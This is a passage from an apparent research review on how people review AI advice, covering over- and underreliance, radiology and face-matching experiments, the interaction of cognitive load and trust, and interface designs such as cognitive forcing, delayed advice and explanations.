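In the same example, the system is right about 99.9% of the prescriptions it does not flag. The doctor should therefore have little trust in an alert but a lot in the absence of one, which is what Lee and See meant by functional specificity. The high override rates described in the previous section fit the cry-wolf account but do not prove it.

Low trust can also come from a person's background or values. In the dermatology study, each extra decade of experience was associated with slightly lower trust. That decrease in trust was in turn associated with about one percentage point fewer corrections after right advice and about one point more resistance to wrong advice. These effects are tiny, and doctors with more than five years of experience gained about as much accuracy from the AI as newer doctors did.

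Some objections to AI have little to do with its accuracy. Among the Greek teachers whose comments expressed reservations, three in four raised moral or ethical concerns, such as whether an AI could take account of a student's illness or family circumstances. Only one in four mentioned technical limits. A more accurate grading system might not persuade those with moral or ethical concerns, and they may be right, because a mark can match the answer key and still not reflect something that matters.

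### Good advice that people do not use

The clearest evidence of how much accuracy people lose by giving good advice too little weight comes from radiology. Agarwal and colleagues asked 227 radiologists to estimate the chance of disease from chest X-rays of real patients. The radiologists saw some cases with the AI's estimates, some with the patient's clinical history, some with both and some with neither. The researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. That average could be wrong about who was ill, but many of these conditions have no definitive test.

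On its own, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but its help did not improve their average accuracy. When the radiologists could see the AI's estimates, their own were 18% closer to them, so they did not ignore the AI. Clinical history, which the AI did not use, brought the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the specialists' verdict.

Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. The AI made radiologists more accurate when its estimate strongly indicated that a disease was absent, and less accurate when its estimate was in the uncertain middle range. It also helped radiologists who were unsure of their own reading, but reduced accuracy among those who were confident that the patient did not have the disease.

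To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who gives each piece of evidence its proper weight. The comparison uses odds on a logarithmic scale, where independent pieces of evidence simply add up:

log odds of disease = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds from the radiologist's own reading)

An ideal reasoner has b = d = 1 and counts only what the AI adds to their own reading. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence less weight than their own (b was smaller than d), which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated the AI's reading as independent of theirs, although both came from the same X-ray.

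An invented example shows how the second mistake can reduce accuracy. A disease affects 20% of patients. A radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and puts the chance of disease at 60%, while the AI puts it at 40%. The AI's lower estimate is based on the same shadow, so the radiologist should probably move down. But 40% is twice the usual rate, so a radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence would move up to 80%. Even if that radiologist gave the estimate only half its proper weight, they would still move up to 71%.

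Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that if people's only mistake were giving the AI too little weight, its advice would never make their decisions worse, though they would gain less than they could. The harm came from radiologists counting the same evidence twice, so persuading them to trust the AI more could make some of their decisions worse.

The radiologists also did not seem to distrust the AI much. Only 16% said it was inaccurate, and 13% thought it was unlikely to be useful in practice. A reviewer can apparently think well of an AI and still use it too little. Given these mistakes, the researchers calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who cannot see its estimate.

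Many other experiments have found the same shortfall. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g is the difference in standard deviations). But they did worse than the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

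The result depended heavily on which one was better. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
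| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. That seems plausible, but they did not test it.

If people see an AI's answer before deciding and still score lower than the AI, they must have rejected its correct answers more often than they corrected its wrong ones, because accepting every answer would have matched its score. Overreliance therefore cannot explain their lower score. Distrust of the AI may explain it, but they may also have been too confident in their own judgement or unable to tell which answers were wrong.

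The experiments also varied enormously, and the average hides differences between tasks. Combinations fell short in tasks where people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27). In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive but could have been due to chance (g = 0.19). Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference to performance. AI systems have improved a great deal since mid-2023, so the AI is probably better than its reviewer more often now than it was in these experiments.

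Later reviews of medical studies mostly agree. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 15 studies with 498 physicians and found that they made somewhat more accurate diagnoses with a language model than without one (g = 0.20). *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 52 clinical studies and found that AI can help clinicians, but that the two together rarely reach their full potential. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that clinicians with a language model did not always beat the model alone. Epocrates cites a case in which GPT-4 had a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, while physicians who used it scored 76%.

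One possible reason for the shortfall is that experiments rarely let people find out whether the AI deserves their trust. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the Vaccaro analysis. The typical study had 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only ten of the papers included conditions with feedback.

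Berger and colleagues found that human-AI combinations did slightly better than the best of the person or the AI alone when people got feedback (g = 0.12) and slightly worse when they did not (g = −0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap between feedback and no feedback was larger when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, the combination did clearly worse than the best of the two alone (g = −0.31), while with both it tended to do better (g = 0.30, 95% credible interval −0.18 to 0.48).

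None of the studies randomly assigned feedback, so those that provided it may have differed in other ways. In three studies with data on every decision, people learned to follow a better AI over time, but only when the task gave them useful signals about when the AI was right. This fits the idea that people stay too sceptical partly because they never see the errors their overrides cause.

### When people are right to override

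Distrust helps when the advice is bad. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues showed 295 people 80 faces, half real and half AI-generated. Each face came with guidance, which the researchers attributed to an AI for some participants and to other people for the rest. The guidance was right exactly half the time, no better than chance, but participants did not know this.

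People rejected the guidance much more often when it was wrong (22.7 of 40 faces, on average) than when it was right (9.7 of 40). Their accuracy was 66%, compared with 50% for someone who always followed the guidance. If they kept rejecting at those rates, they would be more accurate than any adviser that was right less than about 70% of the time. In the hiring experiment described at the start, people also changed biased scores more than unbiased ones.

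Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the guidance strategically, relying on it when it was useful. A simpler explanation is that people could often judge the faces for themselves. Someone who ignored the guidance and got 66% of the faces right would agree with it on 26.4 of the faces where it was right and 13.6 where it was wrong. People in the study agreed with it on 30.3 and 17.3, so the guidance raised agreement by about four faces whether it was right or wrong. Their overrides were useful because they had some ability to judge the faces, and they seem to have had no separate ability to tell when the guidance was unreliable.

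People with more favourable attitudes to AI were worse at telling right guidance from wrong when they thought it came from an AI. Given how Pearson and colleagues counted hits and false alarms, d′ measures this ability. For each extra point on a five-point attitude scale, d′ was 0.19 lower, compared with a group average of 0.87. The link appeared for questions about negative feelings towards AI, such as finding it sinister, but not for questions about its benefits. Attitudes to AI made no significant difference among people who thought the guidance came from humans.

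Participants who said they had not used the guidance were right about 70% of the faces, while those who said they had always used it were right about 62%. Both groups agreed with right guidance on an average of 29.6 of 40 faces, but the non-users agreed with wrong guidance on only 14.0 faces, compared with 20.1 for the others. Distrust may have helped the non-users catch more errors without rejecting more right answers, but skill may also explain the difference, because people who were good at judging faces had less need of guidance. If an AI were right about 95% of the faces and the non-users rejected its right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, they would be right about 74% of the faces, much less often than the AI alone.

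## How do load and trust affect each other?

Cognitive load may change how much reviewers trust an AI, and distrust may add to their load by giving them more to check. The effect of distrust on accuracy may also depend on load. For example, distrust might help only those reviewers who have time to act on it.

### Does load change trust?

Load could raise or lower trust. A busy person might see the AI as welcome help or as one more thing to deal with. Load can also make people overestimate the AI's accuracy by causing them to miss more of its errors. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and its reviewer notices half of its errors. The AI then seems to the reviewer to be right 90% of the time. If the reviewer notices only a fifth of the errors because of load, the AI seems to be right 96% of the time, and trust may rise as a result.

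One experiment did find more trust in AI under load. In *Trust in AI Under Pressure*, De Marco, Indraccolo and colleagues (2025) gave people 36 dilemmas about entertainment, practical matters such as law and medicine, and moral questions. For each dilemma, participants chose between two answers, one labelled at random as an expert AI's and the other as a human expert's. Participants who had to remember an eight-digit string while choosing picked the answers labelled as the AI's more often. The conference abstract gives no sample size or effect size, so the result is weak evidence by itself. The experiment also measured choices, which are closer to reliance than to trust.

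Studies of clinicians seem to show the opposite, but they measured other things. According to Rezaeian and colleagues, Choudhury and colleagues found that higher cognitive workload reduced clinicians' intent to use an AI tool called the blood utilization calculator. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues, 2025) lists what is apparently the same study as showing that workload lowers trust, although intent to use a tool is not the same as trust in it.

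*Clinicians' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence* (Shamszare and Choudhury, 2023) surveyed 265 healthcare professionals in the United States. Those who expected AI to reduce their workload trusted it considerably more (a standardised coefficient of 0.66). But only about 17% of respondents had used AI in their practice, so the survey mostly captured expectations. Respondents may also have expected more help from AI because they already trusted it.

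In *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids* (Pearson, Welk and colleagues, 2016), 126 students chose a route for a military convoy. A computer map favoured one route and a human intelligence officer recommended another. Students who reported a higher workload trusted the map less (β = −0.23), but their choice of route did not differ significantly. Their answers to the different workload questions were not very consistent with each other (Cronbach's alpha was 0.49, and researchers usually want at least 0.7), so the workload scores are unreliable. The students also rated workload and trust after choosing a route, so a confusing map could have caused both the high workload and the low trust.

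In *Unveiling users' algorithm trust* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 51 students estimated weights with an algorithm's advice under different levels of cognitive load and time pressure. Time pressure made the students follow the algorithm more, yet they rated their trust in it lower afterwards. Cognitive load did not significantly change how much advice they adopted. Time pressure again had an effect in a further experiment with 54 people.

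This result may explain part of the conflict. The memory experiment measured people's choices, while most studies linking load to lower trust asked about attitudes or intentions. Someone in a hurry might rely on an algorithm because they have no time for anything else, and feel uneasy about it later.

The kind of load also seems to matter. In *Effects of Secondary Task Modality and Processing Code on Automation Trust*, Phillips and Madhavan had 81 students use an automated aid that was right 70% of the time to search X-ray images of luggage for knives. For half of the images, the students also listened to songs and counted either the word "me" or a particular sound, or read text on the screen and counted either the word "me" or a symbol.

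| Second task | Trust score, without → with the task | Share of the aid's "knife" verdicts accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count a word in songs | 63.5 → 59.8 | 74% → 70% |
| Count a sound in songs | 46.2 → 50.6 | 65% → 72% |
| Count a word in text | 47.0 → 49.9 | 58% → 65% |
| Count a symbol in text | 54.0 → 49.3 | 66% → 68% |

Trust rose with two of the tasks and fell with the other two. Students who counted symbols trusted the aid less but accepted slightly more of its warnings. Phillips and Madhavan suggest that this task kept students alert enough to notice the aid's errors but made them less sure of their own judgement. They had predicted a different pattern and came up with this explanation after seeing the results. The groups were small, and the change in accepted warnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.054).

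Accepting more of these warnings might not have helped, because only 20% of the bags contained a knife. If the aid was equally accurate for bags with and without knives, about 63% of its knife warnings were false alarms.

These studies mostly measured trust once or twice, after many decisions, but people can revise their trust after every output. *How Cognitive Load Affects Dynamic Trust Calibration in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports evidence that load affects some of the ways people update their trust but not others. If so, an average trust score could stay the same while people learned the wrong things about the AI. For example, a reviewer under high load might still notice an obvious failure but miss a subtle one.

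Harder tasks may also raise trust because people doubt themselves more. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* cites work by Sato and colleagues in which trust rose with task difficulty, but notes that researchers do not yet know whether the increased trust leads to overreliance when load is high.

### Load can change reliance while trust stays the same

In *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, Daly (2002) varied both load and trust. The 40 participants, US Air Force graduate students and officer trainees, directed aircraft in a simulated battle. They could accept the system's recommendations or direct each aircraft by hand. For high load, Daly increased the number of friendly and enemy aircraft and other resources by a factor of about 2.5. To lower trust, Daly told half of the participants that an enemy had attacked the system and made its recommendations about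 15% less reliable. Each combination of load and trust had ten participants.

| | Trust afterwards (1–6) | Recommendations accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low load, no warning | 4.72 | 82% |
| Low load, warning of attack | 3.54 | 42% |
| High load, no warning | 4.90 | 84% |
| High load, warning of attack | 3.38 | 62% |

The warning lowered trust by more than a point, and load did not significantly affect trust. But among people who had read the warning, those with high load accepted 20 percentage points more recommendations than those with low load. Without the warning, load raised acceptance by only 2 percentage points. Participants who had read the warning and were under high load seem to have used the system even though they still distrusted it.

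Daly compared the groups in pairs, which does not directly test whether load affected distrustful people more than trusting ones. A direct test, calculated from the thesis's figures, gives p ≈ 0.055, which is suggestive evidence at best. A 2004 article by Biros (the thesis supervisor), Daly and Gunsch probably reports the same experiment. Pearson and colleagues cite that article for the finding that higher workload goes with more reliance, but in the thesis this was true mainly of people who distrusted the system.

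The experiment does not show whether the extra reliance did harm, because Daly did not analyse participants' performance. The software could not produce faulty recommendations on demand, so the advice was as good after the warning as before. Participants' distrust was therefore mistaken, and the pressure to accept more recommendations may even have helped them.

A recent US Army study also found that people's use of automation did not follow their trust in it. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) asked 17 military aviators to manage four simulated flight tasks at once. The aviators could hand any task to automation at any time. If their performance on a task dropped too far, a prompt suggested handing it over.

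Aviators were more likely to follow a prompt when their workload was higher. Their workload ratings averaged 20.8 when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they did not. Neither their general readiness to trust automation nor their trust in this system predicted whether they followed prompts or how long they left the automation running. They used the automation about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable.

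However, 17 people are too few to rule out a moderate link between trust and use. The workload finding is also only a correlation. Ranes and colleagues varied the order of easier and harder periods within each session, but this order did not predict how much the aviators used automation. The prompts appeared when an aviator was already doing badly, so aviators may have followed them because they could see they were failing. The aviators also did not have to decide whether a particular answer was right, as people reviewing AI output do.

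### Does distrust add to load?

If distrust leads people to check more outputs, it should add to their workload and can turn a manageable job into an overload. Suppose a reviewer gets 120 outputs an hour and needs 60 seconds to check one or 5 seconds to accept one unchecked. A trusting reviewer who checks 20% of them needs 32 minutes, while a distrustful reviewer who checks 80% needs 98 minutes. The distrustful reviewer therefore has to work faster, check less or fall behind.

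Evidence from drivers fits this account. *Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation* reports that drivers with low trust in automation rated their total workload at 4.88, compared with 4.24 for those with high trust. The gap came mainly from mental demand and effort, as one would expect if distrustful drivers watched the automation more closely. But the groups may have differed in more than trust. Nervous drivers, for instance, might trust automation less and find any drive more tiring.

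In another experiment, reported in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, making the system's advice less reliable reduced people's trust from 3.14 to 2.30. People also took longer to reach correct decisions, 17.2 seconds instead of 14.3, but did not report a significantly higher workload (p = 0.10). They may have worked longer without feeling more burdened, much as the programming students described earlier did not notice that AI had slowed their reactions. The delay may have come from distrust or from having more errors to sort out.

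*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reports that people relied on an AI more, and rated their cognitive load lower, when it showed high confidence. High confidence gives people a reason to stop thinking about a case. But if the AI showed higher confidence on easier cases, their easiness could explain some of the difference.

Saito and Yamada (2026), in *Performance Trust in AI Reduces Cognitive Workload*, looked for the same link in office work. They asked 23 employees to create images for new service proposals, sometimes by writing prompts and sometimes by pressing a button. Employees could retry up to five times for each theme. They then rated how much mental "fuel" they had left and how reliable and capable the AI seemed. Higher trust was associated with lower workload (β = −0.385), after controlling for the theme and whether they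 had written prompts.

Saito and Yamada measured trust but did not change it, so this does not show that trust reduces workload, despite the paper's title. An employee who got a good image on the first attempt would have had both less work and more reason to trust the AI. Saito and Yamada also seem to have treated 92 ratings as independent when calculating the p-values for the simple correlations, although the ratings came from only 23 people. Employees could see at once whether an image suited them, whereas reviewers often have to look for errors that are not obvious, so a lower workload for reviewers could mean that they checked less.

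Low trust and low load can also occur together. In *Collaboration Satisfaction in Human–AI Teams*, an experiment with 100 people, adding an AI to a team reduced both members' trust in the team and their cognitive load. An AI that takes over some of the work can save more effort than distrust adds. By contrast, using automation improved the Army aviators' scores but did not lower their workload ratings. Ranes and colleagues think the aviators kept monitoring tasks they had handed over.

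### Is the joint effect on accuracy more than the sum?

Load and distrust interact if the effect of distrust on accuracy depends on how loaded the reviewer is. Suppose, as an invented example, that a check always finds the right answer. With enough time, trusting reviewers check 20% of outputs and distrustful ones check 80%, and both accept the rest. Under heavy load, nobody can check anything, so trusting reviewers accept every output. Distrustful reviewers might rely on their unaided judgement, which is right 75% of the time in this example, or might accept the outputs despite their doubts.

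| Reviewer | Accuracy if the AI is right 90% of the time | Accuracy if the AI is right 60% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low load, high trust | 92% | 68% |
| Low load, low trust | 98% | 92% |
| High load, high trust | 90% | 60% |
| High load, low trust, uses own judgement | 75% | 75% |
| High load, low trust, accepts anyway | 90% | 60% |

With the better AI, distrust raises accuracy by 6 percentage points when reviewers have time to check, and load lowers a trusting reviewer's accuracy by 2 points. If these effects simply added up, a loaded and distrustful reviewer would be right 96% of the time. Instead, they would be right 90% of the time if they accepted the AI's answer anyway, or 75% if they fell back on their own judgement, because distrust improves accuracy only through checking, and load makes checking impossible. With the worse AI, falling back on their own judgement is the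 better response, but their accuracy is still below the 84% that adding the effects would give.

Real reviewers will rarely be this consistent, but the same reasoning suggests which errors to expect from each combination of load and trust. The last column gives acceptance rates from Daly, the only direct evidence here from an experiment that manipulated both.

| Combination | What the reviewer may do | Error to expect | Direct evidence |
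| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low load, high trust | Has time to check but sees little reason to | Some overreliance | Accepted 82%; errors not measured |
| Low load, low trust | Checks more, or rejects on suspicion | Few errors after a check; underreliance without one | Accepted 42%; errors not measured |
| High load, high trust | Accepts with little or no checking | The most overreliance | Accepted 84%; errors not measured |
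| High load, low trust | Falls back on unaided judgement | Underreliance, plus the reviewer's own mistakes | Accepted 62%, which fits a mixture of both responses; errors not measured |
| High load, low trust | Accepts despite doubt | Overreliance | The same group as in the row above |

There is also indirect support for the combination of high load and high trust. The review *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* concludes that automation bias and complacency tend to increase under high workload, and that people in such settings often consciously choose to rely on automation they know is imperfect. This could equally describe a distrustful reviewer who accepts an output to save time.

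Daly's thesis also describes an earlier experiment by Fields that shows how people can doubt information without checking it. Participants worked with a simulated command system and could contact someone to verify suspicious information. Some said they had been too busy to do so, and others said they had forgotten they could. Believing that an enemy had tampered with the system did not change how much they relied on it.

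Reviewers who are under high load and distrust the AI may choose whichever response takes less work. In Daly's simulation, directing an aircraft by hand took at least three mouse clicks, while a single menu item accepted all the current recommendations, so load favoured acceptance. Load would favour rejection where dismissing an alert takes one click and acting on it takes several. The New York clinicians may be an example, since they accepted a smaller share of reminders when they received more per visit, although nobody measured their trust.

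Very few experiments vary both load and trust. *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers*, a student thesis, comes close. It compared advice from ChatGPT with advice from another participant, with and without time limits. Neither the source nor the time limits significantly affected how often people took the advice, and the two did not interact. But the source of advice is only a rough stand-in for trust, and the time limits always came in the second half, when people had had more practice.

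Other studies measure load and trust without controlling them. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* examines how well people take over when automation stops. When the automation had done a smaller part of the job, people who reported a higher workload than others were less accurate after taking over. People were more accurate when they trusted the automation more than they usually did. An earlier study, in which the automation did more of the job, found that higher trust went with worse performance. These results suggest that the effect of trust may depend on what the automation does, but neither study compared the four combinations of high and low load and trust.

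Cao's trial will not show whether load and trust interact, because it does not vary people's trust. A better test would assign people to high or low load, give them different information about the AI's reliability, and include both right and wrong outputs. It would also need more participants than Daly had. If results varied between people as much as in Daly's groups, researchers would need about 80 people for an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 18 percentage points, the size Daly's figures suggest. If the true interaction were half as large, they would need about 320.

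## Which interface changes help reviewers catch errors, and at what cost?

Designers of review software can change when the AI's output appears, what information comes with it, and what the reviewer has to do before accepting it, though they often cannot reduce the reviewer's workload or improve the AI. To evaluate an interface change, they need to know how many more wrong outputs reviewers catch, how many more right outputs they reject, and how much time or cognitive load the change adds.

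The number of errors caught is misleading by itself, because reviewers also catch more errors when they reject more outputs overall, including correct ones. An interface that helps reviewers tell right outputs from wrong ones raises their sensitivity (d′), while one that only makes them more willing to reject outputs lowers their criterion (c).

### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing adds a step that makes people think before they can accept AI advice. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt snap judgements. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI in *To Trust or to Think*. They argued that people rarely weigh each recommendation on its merits, and instead form a general view of whether to follow the AI. Explanations may then help little, because people can take the presence of an explanation as a sign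 that the AI is competent.

The researchers asked 199 online workers to reduce the carbohydrates in meals shown in photos. For each meal, participants chose which of about ten listed ingredients to remove, then chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrates for 75% of the meals. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In the three forcing designs, participants had to click a button to see the suggestion, answer before they saw it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

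| | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | 64% | 48% | – |
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| Rated difficulty of the task (1–5) | 2.86 | 2.84 | 3.66 |
| Rated complexity of the system (1–5) | 2.64 | 2.95 | 3.19 |

Forcing clearly reduced overreliance, but people still did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. Forcing did not significantly change accuracy across all meals. The AI was right on three-quarters of the meals, so the figures imply that, when its advice was right, people found the right ingredient in about 72% of meals if the advice appeared at once and about 67% with forcing. This rough estimate from adjusted averages suggests that people benefited less from good advice with forcing,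 which offset most of the gain from catching more errors.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex but no more difficult. Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, but the evidence for this is mixed. With wrong advice, forcing raised the share of complete answers with the best choice for both ingredients from 2% to 11% among these people and from 3% to 6% among the others, and the smaller increase could be chance. However, the two groups improved about equally at finding the ingredient to remove (by 21 and 17 percentage points).

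### Answering first when the AI gets worse

Answering first did not help in a more recent medical trial. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them all physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Half saw the AI's classification before hearing each recording. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the AI's classification and could change their answer.

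The researchers told everyone at the start that the AI was 96% accurate in testing. It was correct on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the sound and its picture on the screen also came from different recordings, which was an extra clue of a problem.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. People who answered before seeing the AI's answer did no better overall than people who saw it first. In the last block, they judged 52% of the recordings correctly, compared with 65% for the other group. The AI was always wrong in that block, so these figures are also the shares of wrong outputs that people rejected, and random guessing would have rejected about 50%.

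The trial does not show that answering first does harm. The gap between the groups changed significantly across the blocks (p = 0.037), but a simple comparison of the last block alone, calculated from the reported averages and spread, gives p ≈ 0.09 and a 95% range from 27 points worse to 2 points better. A large benefit in that block is therefore unlikely.

People in the answer-first group were about as accurate on their own in the last block as in the first. Although they had done the independent thinking that cognitive forcing is supposed to produce, their accuracy dropped after they saw the AI's answer. Every time they switched to the AI's answer in the last block, they replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

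This may have been sensible, given what the researchers had told them. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time alone and believes the AI is right 96% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the doctor should expect the AI to be right in 89% of their disagreements, so it makes sense to switch. But if the AI is really right only 50% of the time, it is right in only 25% of the disagreements. A doctor who answers first can see that they disagree with the AI, but not which of them is wrong.

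Schlicker and colleagues similarly suggest that participants doubted themselves rather than the AI. Participants' confidence in their first answers fell over the blocks, even though those answers did not get worse. Their trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Afterwards, just 6 of the 48 participants mentioned the AI's decline unprompted, and 18 reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes.

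The two experiments differ in too many ways to say exactly why forcing reduced overreliance in one and not the other. For example, anyone can see that the AI has missed the rice on a plate, but a faint heart murmur leaves more room for self-doubt. Buçinca and colleagues also combined three forcing designs in their main comparison. They found no significant differences between the three, but that does not establish that answering first works by itself.

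### Questions about an AI's plan

Some AI systems show a plan before starting a long task, so that users can check whether it matches their request. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing steps for reviewing such plans. Their 214 participants each reviewed five plans and the drafts based on them, for tasks such as analysing product reviews or tidying up council meeting minutes. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps.

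After participants rated how ready the work was, one group had to say what the AI had assumed in at least one step of the plan. Another group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback on it.

People who answered the assumptions question accepted the fewest flawed outputs, significantly fewer than those who answered the what-if question (p = 0.008). But they did not accept significantly fewer than people who just clicked "Proceed", the comparison that matters most to a designer deciding whether to add a question. The assumptions group also rejected the fewest sound outputs, though that difference could be due to chance. Overall workload ratings did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.39).

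The paper's statistical model gives the opposite result. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group's odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of the "Proceed" group (an odds ratio of 0.45). In the model, people also did better on flawed plans than on sound ones, while the raw results show the opposite. The researchers may have coded accuracy backwards in the model, in which case the assumptions question would look helpful. Without a correction or a replication, the experiment is weak evidence for adding the question.

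The two kinds of question also differed in how they were written. An AI model wrote the assumptions questions for each step of each plan, with possible answers to choose from, whereas the what-if questions followed a fixed template. A question tailored to a particular step might direct reviewers' attention to an error regardless of the kind of thinking it requires.

Participants rated the combination of both questions as significantly more helpful than either question alone, but it did not significantly reduce overreliance. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that several questions in a row may divide people's attention.

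### Delaying or withholding advice

A designer can also leave the reviewer's task unchanged and show the AI's advice later or less often. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested this in three experiments in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. People judged whether two photos showed the same man, with advice from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. Normally the advice appeared with the photos. In one experiment, people could instead ask for the AI's verdict, and in another they could ask for its percentage rating of the faces' similarity. In the last experiment, people answered first and saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted them.

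None of these changes significantly affected overall accuracy. People followed the AI's advice more when they had asked for its verdict and less when they had asked for a similarity rating. They were also less likely to follow advice that appeared only when it contradicted their first answer. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed or selective advice can reduce overreliance while increasing underreliance.

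That is a poor exchange when the AI is this good, because there were more than 12 right verdicts for every wrong one.

Showing advice only when it contradicts people can also make the AI seem less accurate than it is, because they never see the many cases in which it agreed with them and was right. Suppose a person judges 80% of the pairs correctly, the AI judges 92.5% correctly, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 pairs, they disagree on 245, and the AI is right on 185 of those, so only 76% of the advice the person sees is correct.

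The result for requested verdicts may have a simpler explanation. People probably ask for help when they are unsure, and being unsure gives them more reason to follow advice, so asking may have had no effect of its own.

Late advice may still be useful under time pressure. In Rieger and Manzey's luggage experiment, a shorter time limit did not lower performance when the advice came after people had inspected the image. The face experiments had no time limit.

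### Explanations

Explanations can make advice easier to accept, whether the advice is right or wrong, even though designers add them to help reviewers spot faulty reasoning.

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* compared several kinds of explanation in an experiment where 288 people each decided on eight loan applications. Some saw similar past cases, how much each piece of information influenced the AI's prediction, or the rules behind the prediction. Others saw counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the prediction. For example, the explanation might say that the AI would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned £3,000 more.

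The counterfactual explanations improved accuracy, although people found them harder to understand. When the AI was right, they also increased reliance on it and reduced cognitive load. These results don't show that people caught more errors, because accuracy can also improve when people accept more correct predictions. Explanations of how much each piece of information influenced the prediction, the kind researchers have studied most, did not improve accuracy compared with the other conditions.

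Load can also change without a significant change in accuracy. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 22 doctors diagnose lung conditions with a conversational AI that explained its reasoning as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The format made no significant difference to the doctors' accuracy, but they rated their workload lowest with the decision tree and took longest with the flowchart. They trusted and liked highlighted text most.

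However, the doctors made too few mistakes for the experiment to show which format best helps people catch errors. They were right 97.5% of the time with a more reliable version of the AI and 95.5% with a less reliable one, and made only about 30 mistakes in 880 diagnoses. Chu and colleagues do show that the format people trust most is not necessarily the one that takes the least effort.

Fluent explanations can do harm when the reader cannot check them. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which nearly 800 people, including laypeople and primary care physicians, used an AI tool for skin conditions. With explanations from a language model, laypeople's accuracy rose by about 13% when the AI was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong. If these are percentage points, the explanations improved laypeople's overall accuracy only if the AI was right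 more than about 62% of the time. This suggests that the explanations made laypeople more likely to accept the AI's answer without making them better at judging it. The physicians did not show this pattern, perhaps because they could compare the explanation with what they already knew.

### Evidence without a recommendation

Hypothesis-driven support helps people explore the evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending one. Benk and Miller compared it with ordinary recommendations in the word-theme experiment described earlier, and only the recommendations significantly lowered people's criterion.

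People given hypothesis-driven support took 48.5 seconds per decision on average, compared with 28.9 seconds for those given a plain recommendation, and were no more accurate. The support may have helped them learn, since sensitivity rose in every group between the ten practice trials and the ten test trials, but rose most in theirs. People given a recommendation, with or without an explanation, also lowered their criterion between practice and test, whereas those given hypothesis-driven support did not.

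The lower criterion is not necessarily a mistake, although Benk and Miller call it a hidden bias. The baseline criterion in their model was 1.16, so people were very reluctant to say that a theme was present. If half the sets contained the theme and both kinds of error were equally bad, the best criterion would be 0. The recommendations moved people closer to that value. A forensic analyst who might accuse an innocent person has good reason to keep a high criterion. For other work, keeping the criterion where it was may not be worth 20 seconds per decision.

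### Warnings about particular outputs

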